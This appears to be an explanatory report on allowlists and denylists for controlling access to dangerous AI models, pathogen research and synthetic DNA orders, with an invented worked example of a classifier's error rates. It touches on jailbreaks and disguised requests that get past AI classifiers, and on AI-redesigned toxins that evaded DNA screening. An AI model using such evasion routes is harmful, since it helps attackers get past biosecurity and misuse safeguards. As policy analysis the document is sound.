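# Allowlists and denylists for access to dangerous AI capabilities

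## What allowlists and denylists are and how their errors differ

An allowlist is a rule that refuses by default and permits only the users, uses or items on a list. A denylist permits by default and refuses only what is on the list. Older texts call them whitelists and blacklists. The security writer Bruce Schneier (2011) pointed out in *Whitelisting vs. Blacklisting* that both are much older than computers. In his examples, an office lock is an allowlist because it opens only for people with a key, and a casino's book of banned gamblers is a denylist because everyone else may play.

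AI companies and governments now have to choose between allowlists and denylists for some dual-use AI capabilities, meaning those with both legitimate and harmful uses. Some models, for example, can find flaws in software or help with laboratory biology. A hospital's security staff could use such a model to find and fix a hole in their network, but a ransomware gang could use it to find the same hole and break in. The developer can open the model to everyone and block dangerous requests, which is a denylist, or limit it to people it has checked, which is an allowlist. Regulators of pathogens and advanced chips, and companies that sell synthetic DNA, have faced similar choices.

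Allowlists and denylists differ in their default, which is what happens to a person, use or item that no list mentions. *Guide to Application Whitelisting* (Sedgewick, Souppaya and Scarfone, 2015), a manual from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes software that controls which programs may run on a computer. With the same lists, the software can run in three modes for programs on neither list: block them, run them, or prompt the user or an administrator to decide. The manual uses the term "graylist" for things not yet sorted into good or bad. Much regulation works like the third mode. Under a licence requirement, for example, an official decides case by case whether a listed transaction may go ahead.

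### What a list can name

A list of people is simple to apply once the operator has vetted them, which means checking their identity, employer, purpose and security before granting access. Banks call a similar practice "know your customer". A list of uses applies to requests instead. AI companies often enforce one with a classifier, a smaller AI system that blocks requests or answers it assigns to a forbidden category. Anthropic, for instance, lets everyone use Claude Fable 5 but blocks listed cyber uses. A jailbreak is a way of getting past such safeguards with clever prompts. Lists can also name items, such as a pathogen, a type of chip or a model. A developer's list of approved users can't control access to an open-weight model, because anyone can download the model's parameters and run it without the developer's supervision.

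Working systems nearly always combine allowlists and denylists. The US rules on dangerous pathogens begin with a list of items, the "select agents and toxins". Putting a microbe on that list triggers an allowlist of people. HHS, the US health department, tells laboratories that they may not give anyone access before the authorities have approved that person, even if the laboratory only keeps the material in a freezer, because being able to get hold of it counts as access. The approval depends on a denylist. According to the Federal Select Agent Program's *Security Risk Assessments*, an FBI unit uses each applicant's form and fingerprints to look for people whom the USA PATRIOT Act prohibits from having access. The default therefore changes twice. The rules don't restrict unlisted microbes, but they bar unapproved people from listed ones, and an applicant who matches none of the statute's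 prohibitions passes the check.

Proposals for AI are layered in the same way. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, suggests restricting dangerous models to "vetted user groups and use cases", which puts people and uses on one allowlist, and monitoring what those users do. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical developer that trains its assistant to refuse harmful requests, runs classifiers over both questions and answers, and bans accounts that keep making suspicious requests. The developer also verifies customers' identities, mainly to make it hard for banned users to open new accounts, so here vetting supports a denylist.

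### Names and criteria

An allowlist may name chosen users or set criteria that anyone can try to meet. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, used a list of names in April 2026 when it opened an Anthropic model with strong hacking skills to selected customers. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026) describes "an initial allow-list of organizations" that account staff would contact. The same month, OpenAI used criteria when it expanded its trusted access programme, which gives vetted users a model with fewer restrictions than the public version. It added tiers for users willing to authenticate themselves as cybersecurity defenders, though OpenAI still judges who meets the criteria.

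The NIST manual describes essentially the same choice for software. An administrator can list each approved program by its cryptographic hash, a value computed from a file's contents that changes when the contents change. This is precise, but the list goes out of date with every update, because the patched program has a different hash and the computer may refuse to run it. The administrator can instead approve a publisher and allow whatever that publisher signs. This list needs changing only when a new publisher appears or an existing one replaces its signing key, but it also allows old versions with known security flaws.

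Much the same trade-off applies to people. A list of names leaves out every competent defender its compilers have never heard of. A criterion such as "works in a bank's security team" covers new recruits without anyone editing a list, but also covers dishonest ones.

### Fail-safe defaults

The classic argument for refusing by default comes from the shared computers of the 1960s and 1970s, which held many people's files. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) set out eight design principles for protecting such files. One of them, "fail-safe defaults," is to "base access decisions on permission rather than exclusion." Saltzer and Schroeder credit this principle to a suggestion by E. Glaser in 1965.

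Saltzer and Schroeder give two reasons for refusing access by default. First, the designers of a large system will think too little about some of the objects they have to protect, and a default of refusal protects the ones they neglect. Second, refusing by default makes mistakes easier to notice. A faulty mechanism that grants permission tends to refuse someone it should have admitted, and people soon discover the fault. A faulty mechanism that works by exclusion tends to admit someone it should have refused, which may go unnoticed because ordinary users don't try to access things they shouldn't. In today's terms, an allowlist tends to produce false positives, which are legitimate users or requests that it refuses, and a denylist tends to produce false negatives, which are harmful ones that it lets through.

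Saltzer and Schroeder's argument applies less well to AI models, because it depends on the refused person complaining to someone who can correct the list. A user locked out of a file in 1975 could do that. But a small company that has never heard of an access programme won't complain, and a researcher whose request a model refuses may try another model instead. These errors can go unnoticed, just as an intruder can. Saltzer and Schroeder also treat refusal as the safe outcome. It is safe for the file, but when the person refused is trying to repair a hospital's network, the hospital stays exposed for as long as the refusal lasts. The principle still stands, since they offered it and the other seven as warnings, not absolute rules, but the operator of an allowlist has to look for wrongful refusals and not rely on complaints to reveal them.

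### Enumerating badness

Thirty years after that paper, the firewall designer Marcus Ranum (2005) complained in *The Six Dumbest Ideas in Computer Security* that hardly anyone had taken the advice. The essay lists "Default Permit" first. Early network managers blocked three or so services known to be risky and let everything else in, so they had to race attackers each time a new weakness was discovered. The second idea is "Enumerating Badness", the habit of cataloguing every known threat. Ranum's antivirus package recognised more than 75,000 viruses, and analysts were counting between 200 and 700 new threats a month. Ranum had only about 30 legitimate programs installed, and listing those seemed clearly less work. Ranum had applied the same idea to an online banking site, which held up well with equipment in front of it that passed on only requests matching a complete list of correctly formed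 addresses and diverted the rest.

Managers told Ranum that their networks were too complicated for anyone to list every program in use. Ranum answered that a chief technology officer who does not know roughly what the company's technology is doing cannot plan for capacity or disasters either. This is a fair reply to a company running its own machines, but the comparison sets one person's programs against the whole world's viruses. When Schneier and Ranum debated the subject in 2011, a reader named Kurt Wismer objected beneath Schneier's essay that new legitimate programs far outnumber new malicious ones worldwide. Wismer cited allowlist vendors' data but gave no figures. Whether or not Wismer was right, the difficulty of writing an allowlist depends on whose legitimate uses it has to cover. A bank can list its own uses, but an AI company with a million customers would have to know what all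 of them legitimately do, including work that none of them has thought of yet.

The NIST manual takes a position between the two. It rates allowlisting as potentially much better than conventional antivirus software at stopping new malware, which supports Ranum. It also warns that organisations will need dedicated staff to maintain the list, and that if they apply security repairs quickly, their computers may reject the repaired programs as unknown. The manual strongly recommends allowlists for high-risk machines, but considers them generally infeasible for home and small-office computers that nobody manages centrally.

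### A worked example

Suppose 1,000,000 people have accounts with an AI company (all figures here are invented). Of these, 50,000 legitimately need help finding software flaws and 100 are malicious. The rest never ask for such help.

The company first tries a denylist of uses, enforced by a classifier that blocks 95% of the malicious users. Because defenders and attackers ask similar things, it also blocks 10% of the legitimate ones. Five attackers get through, and the company wrongly refuses 5,000 people. Of everyone it blocks, the malicious share is

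95 / (95 + 5,000) ≈ 1.9%.

The classifier catches nearly every attacker, but about 98 in every 100 people it blocks are innocent, because innocent users far outnumber attackers. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, worked out the same effect for systems that watch computers for break-ins. If two of 100,000 daily events are intrusions, a detector that catches both and raises a false alarm on only one event in a thousand will produce about 100 false alarms a day. Only about 2% of its alarms are then real, and Axelsson expected people to stop caring about them. Catching more attackers would barely help the AI company. If its classifier caught all 100, the share of blocks that are correct would rise from 1.9% to 2.0%. For half of its blocks to be correct, the company would have to cut wrongful refusals from 10% of legitimate users to about 0.2%.

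Now suppose the company switches to an allowlist, and its vetting admits 10,000 legitimate users and one attacker. The allowlist stops four more attackers than the denylist did. It also excludes 40,000 people with a legitimate need, because they failed the vetting or never applied. That is 35,000 more than before, or 8,750 additional exclusions for each additional attacker stopped. Whether this tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how much harm one attacker can do. It probably isn't if the worst outcome is a defaced website, but it may well be if an attacker could shut down a power grid.

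Two changes alter the comparison. First, attackers find a new way to disguise their requests, and the classifier's detection rate falls from 95% to 20%. The denylist now lets 80 attackers through while still refusing 5,000 legitimate users. The allowlist's figures stay the same because 99 of the 100 attackers have no access and so cannot send disguised requests. Compared with the denylist, the allowlist now refuses about 440 more legitimate users for each additional attacker it stops, down from 8,750.

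The other change is that an attacker steals the password of an approved account.

| Invented case | Attackers let through | Legitimate users refused |
|---|---|---|
| Denylist, 95% detection | 5 | 5,000 |
| Denylist after a new method, 20% detection | 80 | 5,000 |
| Allowlist | 1 | 40,000 |
| Allowlist with one stolen account | 2 | 40,000 |

One stolen account raises the number of attackers with access only from one to two, but on an allowlist it may give the thief a model with most of its restrictions removed, under the name of someone the company already trusts. On a denylist of uses, a thief gains little from a stolen account, since every account faces the same classifier. If all 99 excluded attackers stole approved accounts, the allowlist would stop no attackers while still turning away 40,000 legitimate users, and the attackers would need fewer than one in a hundred of the approved accounts.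 A sensible company therefore also applies some of its denylist to approved users. OpenAI tells its approved cybersecurity customers that other safeguards and usage rules still apply to them. An older reason for doing this is Saltzer and Schroeder's observation that the intruder may be an otherwise legitimate user. Their principle of "least privilege" would give each user only the access that the job requires.

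A single policy for all models would make little sense, because the right choice depends heavily on what one attacker can do. Work published in 2025 on "differential access" for cyber defenders describes a range of options based on risk. The developer promotes access to lower-risk abilities, and may even release a model openly. For abilities in the middle, it manages access through tiers for users it has checked. It denies access by default only for the most dangerous abilities, and even then it gives access to a few selected defenders, because attackers may obtain similar abilities elsewhere and find everyone else unprepared.

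### Four questions to ask of any list

Unlike the invented company, real operators don't know how many of their users are malicious, so nobody can fill in the table above for a real list of pathogens, chips or AI users. We can still ask four questions about each list.

Until somebody updates the list, a denylist lets a new method of attack through, while an allowlist blocks new legitimate work, such as a newly patched program whose hash nobody has recorded.

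Evasion means disguising who one is, what one wants or what an item is, and the disguise depends on the kind of list. An attacker gets past a list of forbidden uses by making a request look harmless, and past a list of approved users by passing for one of them. The NIST manual gives a crude software example in which a computer approves programs by filename alone, so an attacker can give a malicious file the name of a common harmless one.

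It matters whom a list wrongly refuses, how many people it wrongly refuses, and whether someone answers their appeals. If no one does, Saltzer and Schroeder's assurance that these mistakes come to light does not hold.

An AI company that picks its users by name has power over who can use its model to defend themselves. Apple has comparable power over the iPhone's store. Schneier noted that it approves every program there chiefly to control the economic environment, while presenting the practice partly as security. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026), a paper on AI and software flaws, grants that a fully closed model can reduce misuse but argues that the benefit to defenders may then depend on "a vendor's private allocation decisions".

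## Oversight of dangerous pathogen research

In the United States, select agent rules allow only approved people in registered laboratories to hold certain microbes and toxins, and separate policies set out which experiments the government will fund. The select agent rules have kept the same basic design for two decades, but the government has replaced or extended the research policies four times since 2012, largely because people disagree about whether to name the pathogens or describe the experiments that cause concern.

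### How the select agent rules work

The process starts with a published list. HHS lists the agents that threaten people, and the Department of Agriculture lists those that threaten animals and plants. In choosing them, officials consider how contagious each agent is, whether treatments exist, how easily someone could produce or genetically alter it, and how heavily an outbreak would burden hospitals, according to a federal notice on FR Tracker. The list includes the poison ricin and the organisms that cause anthrax, smallpox and foot-and-mouth disease.

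A laboratory that wants to keep, use or transfer a listed agent must then register with the Federal Select Agent Program, which the two departments run jointly. At the end of 2024 the program had 230 registered organisations. It had 15 new registrations to consider that year, 12 of them left over from earlier years, and approved seven.

Registration covers only the organisation, so each person who will have access must also pass the FBI's records check. By the end of 2024, 8,902 people had approval. During the year, the programme granted 4,210 approvals, counting renewals and people who work at more than one site, and refused 18 people. This is about one refusal for every 234 approvals, which suggests that scientists who apply rarely fail the check. The most common reason for refusal, in seven cases, was that the applicant was in the country unlawfully. The figures exclude people who never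 applied because they expected to fail, and laboratories that found registration too much trouble.

Approved laboratories stay under supervision and need permission before each transfer of a listed agent. In 2024, the programme approved 231 transfers, carried out 196 inspections and referred 14 matters to the FBI for possible investigation, but suspended no registrations. Since it began in 2003, it has recorded no deaths among laboratory workers and no illnesses among the public from work with listed agents in regulated laboratories.

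That is a good safety record, but it mostly concerns accidents. Deliberate misuse by an approved person is harder for an allowlist to prevent. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a US Army scientist who worked on anthrax vaccines, sent the letters that killed five people in 2001. Ivins died before any trial. A records check would probably not have stopped a respected scientist with no convictions.

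### Fifteen agents and seven kinds of experiment

In 2011 scientists announced that they had made a form of the H5N1 bird flu virus that could pass between mammals. According to Yandell's *Regulating Dangerous Research*, flu researchers voluntarily stopped this line of work until January 2013 so that governments and the public could debate it. People disagreed about whether anyone should do such experiments and whether journals should publish the methods. Vetting the scientists could not have settled the argument, because nobody doubted who they were.

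The government first responded in March 2012 with a policy on "dual use research of concern" that had two lists. One named 15 agents and toxins, including H5N1, Ebola virus and the anthrax bacterium. The other described seven kinds of experiment, such as making an agent more transmissible or resistant to treatment. Federal agencies had to look closely at a project only if it matched both lists, in which case they judged whether its results could readily be misused. A 2014 policy gave universities and other research institutions a similar duty to review their own projects.

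This arrangement was easy to apply because scientists could stop reading if their microbe was not among the 15. It was also narrow, and the government soon added other measures. In 2014 the government paused funding for some experiments on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses, and it ended the pause in December 2017 with a new HHS framework. Klotz and Koblentz, two biosecurity specialists, noted that the framework had taken six years of debate. They thought its principles were reasonable but wanted a stronger review process.

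The 2017 framework applied to work that would enhance a "potential pandemic pathogen", meaning one likely to spread widely and uncontrollably among people and likely to cause severe disease. It did not list pathogens by name, so experts had to judge whether a pathogen met both conditions.

Covid-19 exposed a weakness in reviewing research only on pathogens that both spread easily and have a high fatality rate. The disease kills a small share of the people who catch it, but it spread so easily that it caused enormous harm. In 2022 the government's biosecurity advisers therefore proposed reviewing work on pathogens without a high fatality rate, as Zimmer and Mueller (2022) reported in the *New York Times*. The advisers had begun discussing reforms in January 2020 but put them aside to work on the pandemic, according to Zimmer and Mueller (2023).

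### The 2024 policy and its replacement

In May 2024 the White House published a policy that combined lists and expert judgement. It still checked research against lists of agents and experiments, but covered many more agents. It also added a category for work that could create a pathogen with "enhanced pandemic potential", whether or not the pathogen was on a list.

Many people who had argued about the earlier rules liked this one. It was narrower than a proposal from the previous year that scientists feared would complicate work on cold viruses and herpesviruses, according to a *Science* article republished on the website of the University of Nebraska Medical Center (2024). Tom Inglesby, who had called for tighter rules, described it as "a very big step forward". Allen Segal of the American Society for Microbiology thought it struck a good balance. Zimmer and Mueller (2024) reported that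 the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, a longtime critic of lax oversight, gave it an A minus and praised its clarity but was disappointed that the public would learn so little about the risky projects under review.

The 2024 policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. On 5 May, President Trump signed an executive order that paused "dangerous gain-of-function" research, broadly meaning experiments that make a pathogen or toxin more harmful. The order gave officials 120 days to replace the policy, according to the University of Minnesota's *Dangerous Gain of Function (dGOF)*, a guide for its researchers. Two days after the order, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, withdrew its January 2025 notice on how it would apply the 2024 policy.

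The new policy took more than 14 months. The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) carries the date 20 July 2026, and the White House released it eight days later. It prohibits federal funding for research that meets two conditions:

- The research seeks or achieves one of seven outcomes, or has a substantial risk of achieving one. These include making an agent more harmful or more transmissible, helping it resist treatments or escape immunity, changing which hosts or tissues it can infect, and recreating an extinct agent.
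- The research "could result in significant negative societal consequences", such as an outbreak that overwhelms hospitals or a serious loss to farming.

The seven outcomes are nearly the same as the seven kinds of experiment in the 2012 policy. The main change is that they now apply to any microbe or toxin that can harm people, animals, plants or certain materials, instead of only to 15 named agents.

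| Policy | What brought a project under it |
|---|---|
| 2012 | One of 15 named agents, together with one of seven kinds of experiment |
| 2017 | Enhancing a pathogen likely to be both highly transmissible and highly virulent |
| 2024 | A longer list of agents together with listed outcomes, or work that could create a pathogen with enhanced pandemic potential |
| 2026 | Any biological agent, together with one of seven outcomes and possible serious harm to society |

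The U.S. Government describes the change as a move from a "list-based" to a "risk-based" approach. In this report's terms, the policy is still a denylist, because research that matches none of the outcomes remains eligible for funding, but it now lists uses instead of items. The policy also includes a denylist of institutions. Officials must publish, and review at least once a year, a list of foreign "entities of concern" whose life sciences research abroad the government will not fund. The select agent rules remain in force.

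Between the prohibited and the permitted lies "potential" dangerous gain-of-function research. The procedure for it has several steps.

1. Before applying for money, the lead scientist must state in writing whether the project falls into either the prohibited or the potential category.
2. If it might, the scientist and a committee of at least five experts at the institution weigh its risks and benefits.
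3. If the funding agency is still interested, they write a fuller assessment and a plan for preventing any prohibited work.
4. A single independent board, which serves all federal agencies, reviews the case and makes a recommendation, if practicable within 90 days. It can take 30 days or less in a public health emergency or when national security requires it.

Scientists classify their own projects, so the policy depends on their honesty and foresight. The board may audit up to a quarter of the statements in which scientists declare that a project raises no concern. A scientist who fails to recognise and report prohibited work can lose existing grants and be ineligible for federal life sciences funding for up to five years. The prohibition does not cover purely computational work, including using AI to design new biological agents, unless it involves an entity of concern.

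Much of this oversight system was still unfinished in late 2026. One part of the policy gives agencies 120 days to issue detailed guidance, which would have set a mid-November deadline, and another gives them 180 days. Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of regulatory changes with entries up to 16 November, includes NIH guidance on ordering synthetic DNA but none on the July policy. According to NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy*, the projects NIH stopped in 2025 remain paused until it sets its own requirements.

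### The horsepox gap

In 2017 it emerged that David Evans, a virologist at the University of Alberta in Canada, and colleagues had recreated horsepox, a relative of smallpox thought to be extinct in nature. A drug company had paid for the work, hoping to make a safer smallpox vaccine. Horsepox is not considered a serious danger to people, but critics worried that the work showed others how to recreate smallpox.

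The 2012 policy would not have applied to this project even in an American laboratory with federal money. Its list of experiments included recreating extinct agents, but only those among 15 named agents, which included smallpox but not horsepox. The policy therefore listed both this kind of experiment and the most dangerous virus in the family, but still left out a harmless relative that someone could use to learn the same technique.

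The 2026 policy closes much of this gap. It covers recreating any extinct agent if this could seriously harm society, and its definition of such harm includes an "information hazard". A review board could therefore object to the knowledge an experiment would produce, even if the virus itself was mild. However, the policy works through federal funding. American institutions that receive federal life sciences money must report potentially dangerous projects funded by others, but the White House acknowledges that a full ban on private research would require further legal action. Neither the old policy nor the new one could prevent a privately funded experiment in Canada.

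Adding a pathogen to a list can take years. The law requires a review of the select agent list every two years, but officials did not add the original SARS virus, which caused an international outbreak in 2003, until 2012. They can act faster under pressure. In November 2021 they added certain hybrids of the SARS and Covid-19 viruses through a rule that took effect immediately, though the pandemic was by then nearly two years old. Carrie Wolinetz, a former NIH official, told a Senate committee that policy seldom moves as fast as science, and concluded that oversight needs flexible tools (Wolinetz 2024).

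Broad categories can cover a new pathogen without an amendment, but they are also slow to write. Six years passed between the bird flu announcement and the 2017 framework, and another six and a half before the 2024 policy. A category saves time only after officials have agreed on it and assigned people to apply it.

### The grants that NIH stopped

After the executive order, NIH told researchers in June 2025 that it would end support for dangerous gain-of-function research in certain foreign countries and suspend it elsewhere. It suspended 40 projects that year, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese translation of an article in *Science*. NIH later paused at least several more.

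About half of the 40 suspended projects involved tuberculosis. Tuberculosis kills many people, but scientists do not usually consider it a likely cause of a sudden, dangerous epidemic, because it spreads slowly and doctors can treat it with antibiotics. Some of the other projects studied the antibodies that people produce against deadly viruses, without using any pathogens, and their suspension puzzled scientists.

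If the critics are right about only the tuberculosis projects, around half of the suspensions were false positives. NIH could reply that a pause is not a final refusal, and that some tuberculosis projects may match the wording of the order. Research on drug resistance can involve making bacteria that resist a drug, which is one of the listed outcomes. The requirement of serious harm to society is supposed to spare such projects when the wider danger is small, but someone has to judge that danger, and NIH paused the work before the independent board existed to do so.

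The same rule change that helps with horsepox therefore burdens tuberculosis research. The tuberculosis bacterium was not one of the 15 agents in the 2012 policy, so a laboratory studying it could ignore that policy. Now the laboratory has to show that its experiments are safe enough. Projects that NIH suspended in summer 2025 were still on hold in November 2026, a delay that takes up a large part of a typical grant and may be longer than a junior researcher's contract. The July policy does not provide for an appeal against the board's recommendation.

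Researchers may also avoid a subject before anyone refuses them permission to study it. In his 2010 executive order on select agents (excerpted on CustomsMobile), President Obama noted concerns that the cost and complexity of the rules "could discourage research or other legitimate activities." He asked officials to identify the agents at greatest risk of deliberate misuse, now called Tier 1, so that the strictest security would apply only to them.

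There is some evidence on whether the rules discouraged research. *Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act on select agent research in the United States* (Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2010) counted papers on anthrax and Ebola before and after the select agent rules. The number of papers and authors grew after 2002, so scientists do not appear to have abandoned the field. But researchers left more quickly than in a comparison field, and each million dollars of federal money produced between a half and a fifth as many papers as before. Biodefence funding rose enormously in the same years, which may have hidden some deterrence, and part of the fall in papers per dollar may be due more to the new money than to the rules. The safest reading is that listing an agent made research on it more expensive, and the government paid enough to keep it going.

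Funding restrictions could do more damage than select agent paperwork, which a laboratory can hire a safety officer to handle. The laboratory can't do much about a prohibition on the grants that pay for it. Segal argued that the penalties in the 2026 policy could push scientists away from valuable work. A scientist who overlooks a danger risks losing federal money for up to five years, while reporting a danger that isn't there risks only a delay. We should expect many unnecessary reports, and some scientists will choose easier subjects.

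### Named agents or broad categories

Supporters of a clear list argue that scientists need to know what the rule covers before they write a proposal. If the rule names the agents and the experiments, two laboratories will usually read it the same way, and an official can't easily stretch it to cover research that the government of the day dislikes. Experts immediately criticized the 2025 order, telling *Science* that its wording was vague and too broad, and could block low-risk studies with large benefits, as the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health noted. When the final policy appeared, the microbiology society said its broad categories would hamper the country's response to outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*.

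Supporters of broad categories answer that danger depends on what an experiment does, and that a list of names always reflects past threats. Covid-19 and horsepox are both evidence for this view. Supporters can also argue that a list is easy to get around, because a scientist can switch to an unlisted relative of a listed virus and do much the same experiment without review. Even if nobody does this deliberately, a list encourages institutions to stop considering the danger once they have checked the names.

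The immunologist Gigi Gronvall objected to judging experiments by their outcomes because scientists can't always predict the outcome, which is why they do the experiment. The policy partly addresses this by saying that a project has "the potential" for a listed outcome only if relevant experts would generally expect it with "a non-trivial likelihood". Outcomes that are technically possible but very unlikely don't count. This should protect some routine work, though experts could disagree widely about what "non-trivial" means. The policy is also muddled in places. It allows potential gain-of-function research after review, but defines the required safety plan as "not a plan on how to allow for" such research.

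Lipsitch's position suggests that the argument is about more than how strict the rules should be. Lipsitch had wanted tighter control for years and liked the 2024 policy for being specific. *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (Reardon, 2026) reported that Lipsitch thought the new policy could turn out anywhere "from too permissive to too restrictive". Gronvall went further and said the policy was meant to "put a chill" on infectious disease research generally. Vague rules can fail in both directions because their effect depends on who applies them.

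Supporters of the policy can reasonably reply that under earlier rules, the agencies that funded risky research also reviewed it. NIH director Jay Bhattacharya argued that these agencies would no longer be able to grade their own homework, according to 虎嗅网's translation. The new board must publish its members' names, confirm that they have no conflicts of interest and report on its recommendations every year. If it works quickly and explains its reasoning, scientists will gradually learn what the categories mean, much as lawyers learn what a vague statute means from court decisions.

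The 2024 policy's mix of names and categories seems like the better design to me in principle, because most scientists could check a list and only unusual projects needed a judgement about pandemic potential. But NIH withdrew its instructions for applying the policy the day after it was due to take effect, so there is little evidence of how well it works in practice.

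## Screening orders for synthetic DNA

The select agent rules control who may hold a dangerous microbe, but a laboratory can also start from a genetic sequence in a computer file. It sends the sequence to a company, which makes the DNA and posts it back. In 2002 scientists in New York State made infectious poliovirus from synthetic genetic material, without any live virus. Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026), in *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*, describe how manufacturers then began checking their orders voluntarily.

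A supplier can check both the order and the customer. To check the order, the supplier compares it with a denylist of items, a database of "sequences of concern", which are stretches of DNA linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. The customer check is an allowlist step, in which the supplier asks whether the customer is a real scientist with a good reason for the order. Suppliers often check the customer thoroughly only after the order matches a sequence in the database.

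### Matching sequences

Most screening software searches a large database of known sequences for the closest match to the order, as *Beyond sequence similarity*, a paper on screening methods, explains. If that match is a sequence of concern, the software flags the order. Otherwise the order can go ahead. Sequences are labeled "of concern" mainly because of the organism they come from, so the software can flag a harmless gene just because a regulated microbe carries it.

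Suppliers and software makers wrote the first lists themselves. After the anthrax letters of 2001, Blue Heron Biotech tested a program that compared orders with the genomes of select agents. By 2009 the industry was arguing about how far to rely on such lists. An association founded by five German companies wanted software to search GenBank, NIH's database of all public DNA sequences, for the closest match to each order, and a human expert to judge that match. Two of the largest manufacturers proposed a fully automatic check against a preselected list. This was faster and cheaper but less thorough, and they had withdrawn it by September after critics said that many firms already did better.

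Several organisations now maintain rival tools for screening orders. *Implementing emerging customer screening standards for nucleic acid synthesis* (Carter, Boldrini and Alexanian, 2026) compares four that sort flagged sequences into levels of concern, but the tools have no common scale. The US framework of 2024 let each supplier choose its own software, according to the Center for Health Security (2025) at Johns Hopkins University. Suppliers could also exempt matches with no known risk.

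### False alarms

Short sequences are hard to screen because they can easily resemble dangerous ones by chance. In 2006 a *Guardian* reporter used an invented company name and a London home address to buy a 78-letter fragment of the smallpox genome, which is about 185,000 letters long. Suppliers reportedly did not screen such short orders at the time because of the risk of false alarms.

False positives can be common. In one test, researchers ran BLAST, the leading program for finding similar sequences, against a public protein database. On average, 34% of its results wrongly indicated a resemblance to a pathogen or toxin of concern, according to *Red-teaming as an imperative for strengthening synthetic nucleic acid screening*. The test did not use customers' orders, so we can't conclude that suppliers wrongly flag a third of them. A correct match can also be a false positive, since vaccine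 researchers order pathogen genes for good reasons.

Reviewing flagged orders was already expensive in 2009, when falling DNA prices left suppliers little money for it. The cost may now be coming down. Carter and colleagues cite a 2026 evaluation in which AI models with access to publication records and sanctions lists verified customers as accurately as human experts, at roughly a tenth of the cost. If this works in daily business, suppliers could afford to check many more customers.

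### Redesigned proteins

AI design software can propose new versions of a protein that may do the same job but have sequences too different for a similarity-based screening program to match to the original. In 2023 Microsoft's chief scientific officer, Eric Horvitz, and two colleagues used this approach to redesign the toxin ricin. Nearly all of the redesigned sequences passed screening at four DNA companies, according to The Tech (2025), MIT's student newspaper.

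A larger Microsoft-led study, published in *Science* in October 2025, tested screening tools on AI-redesigned versions of proteins of concern. Microsoft's *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (2025) reports that the tools missed thousands of them. The researchers then worked with the tools' makers on an update. Donlon reported for the trade site GlobalSpec that the updated tools caught 97% of the most dangerous sequences in a second trial.

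This large improvement shows that a denylist can recover from a new method of evasion if friendly researchers find the method first. The remaining 3% may include harmless proteins, because the redesigned proteins were computer predictions and it is unclear how many would have worked. But the trial tested the update on the researchers' own designs, and future software may produce less familiar ones. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* reports that performance still varies from tool to tool.

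A denylist of known sequences therefore becomes less effective as design tools improve, even if nobody invents a new kind of toxin. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, warns that existing safeguards may fail to recognise known hazards in a new form. Suppliers would then catch fewer dangerous orders while still having to handle the same false alarms.

### Screening by predicted function

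One proposed solution is to predict what a protein would do, rather than only check whether its sequence resembles one on a list. The US government's biosecurity advisers suggested exploring this in 2006. Omnyra, a system described in *Function-aware biosecurity screening*, uses AI models trained on proteins to estimate whether a sequence could help cause disease, even if it resembles nothing on a list. It also gives human reviewers a confidence score and shows which features led to the estimate.

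In principle this could reduce both kinds of error, because the software would flag an unfamiliar toxin and clear a harmless gene from a dangerous microbe. It would still be a denylist, but of functions instead of sequences, much as the 2026 pathogen policy replaced named agents with outcomes. It has a similar weakness, because someone must predict the outcome. Natalio Krasnogor, a computing professor who commented on the *Science* study for the Science Media Centre, said that predicting which future synthetic proteins will be dangerous remains a significant challenge. A supplier may also find it harder to justify a refusal to a customer, because a risk score is harder to explain or contest than a match to an Ebola gene.

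A different approach is to watermark AI-generated proteins. NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* describes Google DeepMind's SynthID Bio as a proof of concept for doing this without degrading the proteins' function. A supplier could use a watermark to recognize that AI had designed a protein, but only if the designer used software that adds one.

### Checking the customer

A check on the customer doesn't depend on recognising the DNA sequence ordered. A buyer with no laboratory should look just as suspicious when ordering DNA that encodes an unknown protein as when ordering DNA that encodes ricin.

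Carter and colleagues compared guidance from the US government, the UK government, the International Organization for Standardization, and the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC), an industry body. All four tell suppliers to verify every customer's identity. If an order contains a sequence of concern, the supplier should also verify that the customer is legitimate and has a legitimate use for it. The UK and the IGSC recommend asking these customers for government-issued identification, while the other two don't mention it.

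IBBIS, a Geneva non-profit where two of the three authors work, has turned this guidance into forms. New customers give their contact details, institution and website, and the supplier checks their names against government watchlists. If an order contains a sequence of concern, the supplier might also hold a video call and ask for publications, grants or licences. The customer's biosafety officer can sign to confirm that the institution has approved the work.

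*Beyond sequence similarity* describes customer screening as an independent safeguard that cannot replace sequence screening. In practice it is usually only partly independent, because suppliers begin the thorough check when the software flags an order. If the software fails to recognise a redesigned toxin, the buyer goes through only the basic identity check. To get the full benefit of customer screening, a supplier would have to check the legitimacy of every customer, including the majority who order harmless DNA.

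The strongest evidence for checking customers comes from a published test. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* recounts that 36 of 38 suppliers, including 12 of the 13 International Gene Synthesis Consortium members tested, shipped fragments of the 1918 influenza virus to a fictitious organisation that had no laboratory. A supplier that confirmed every customer's laboratory before shipping should have refused the order, whether or not its software recognised the virus.

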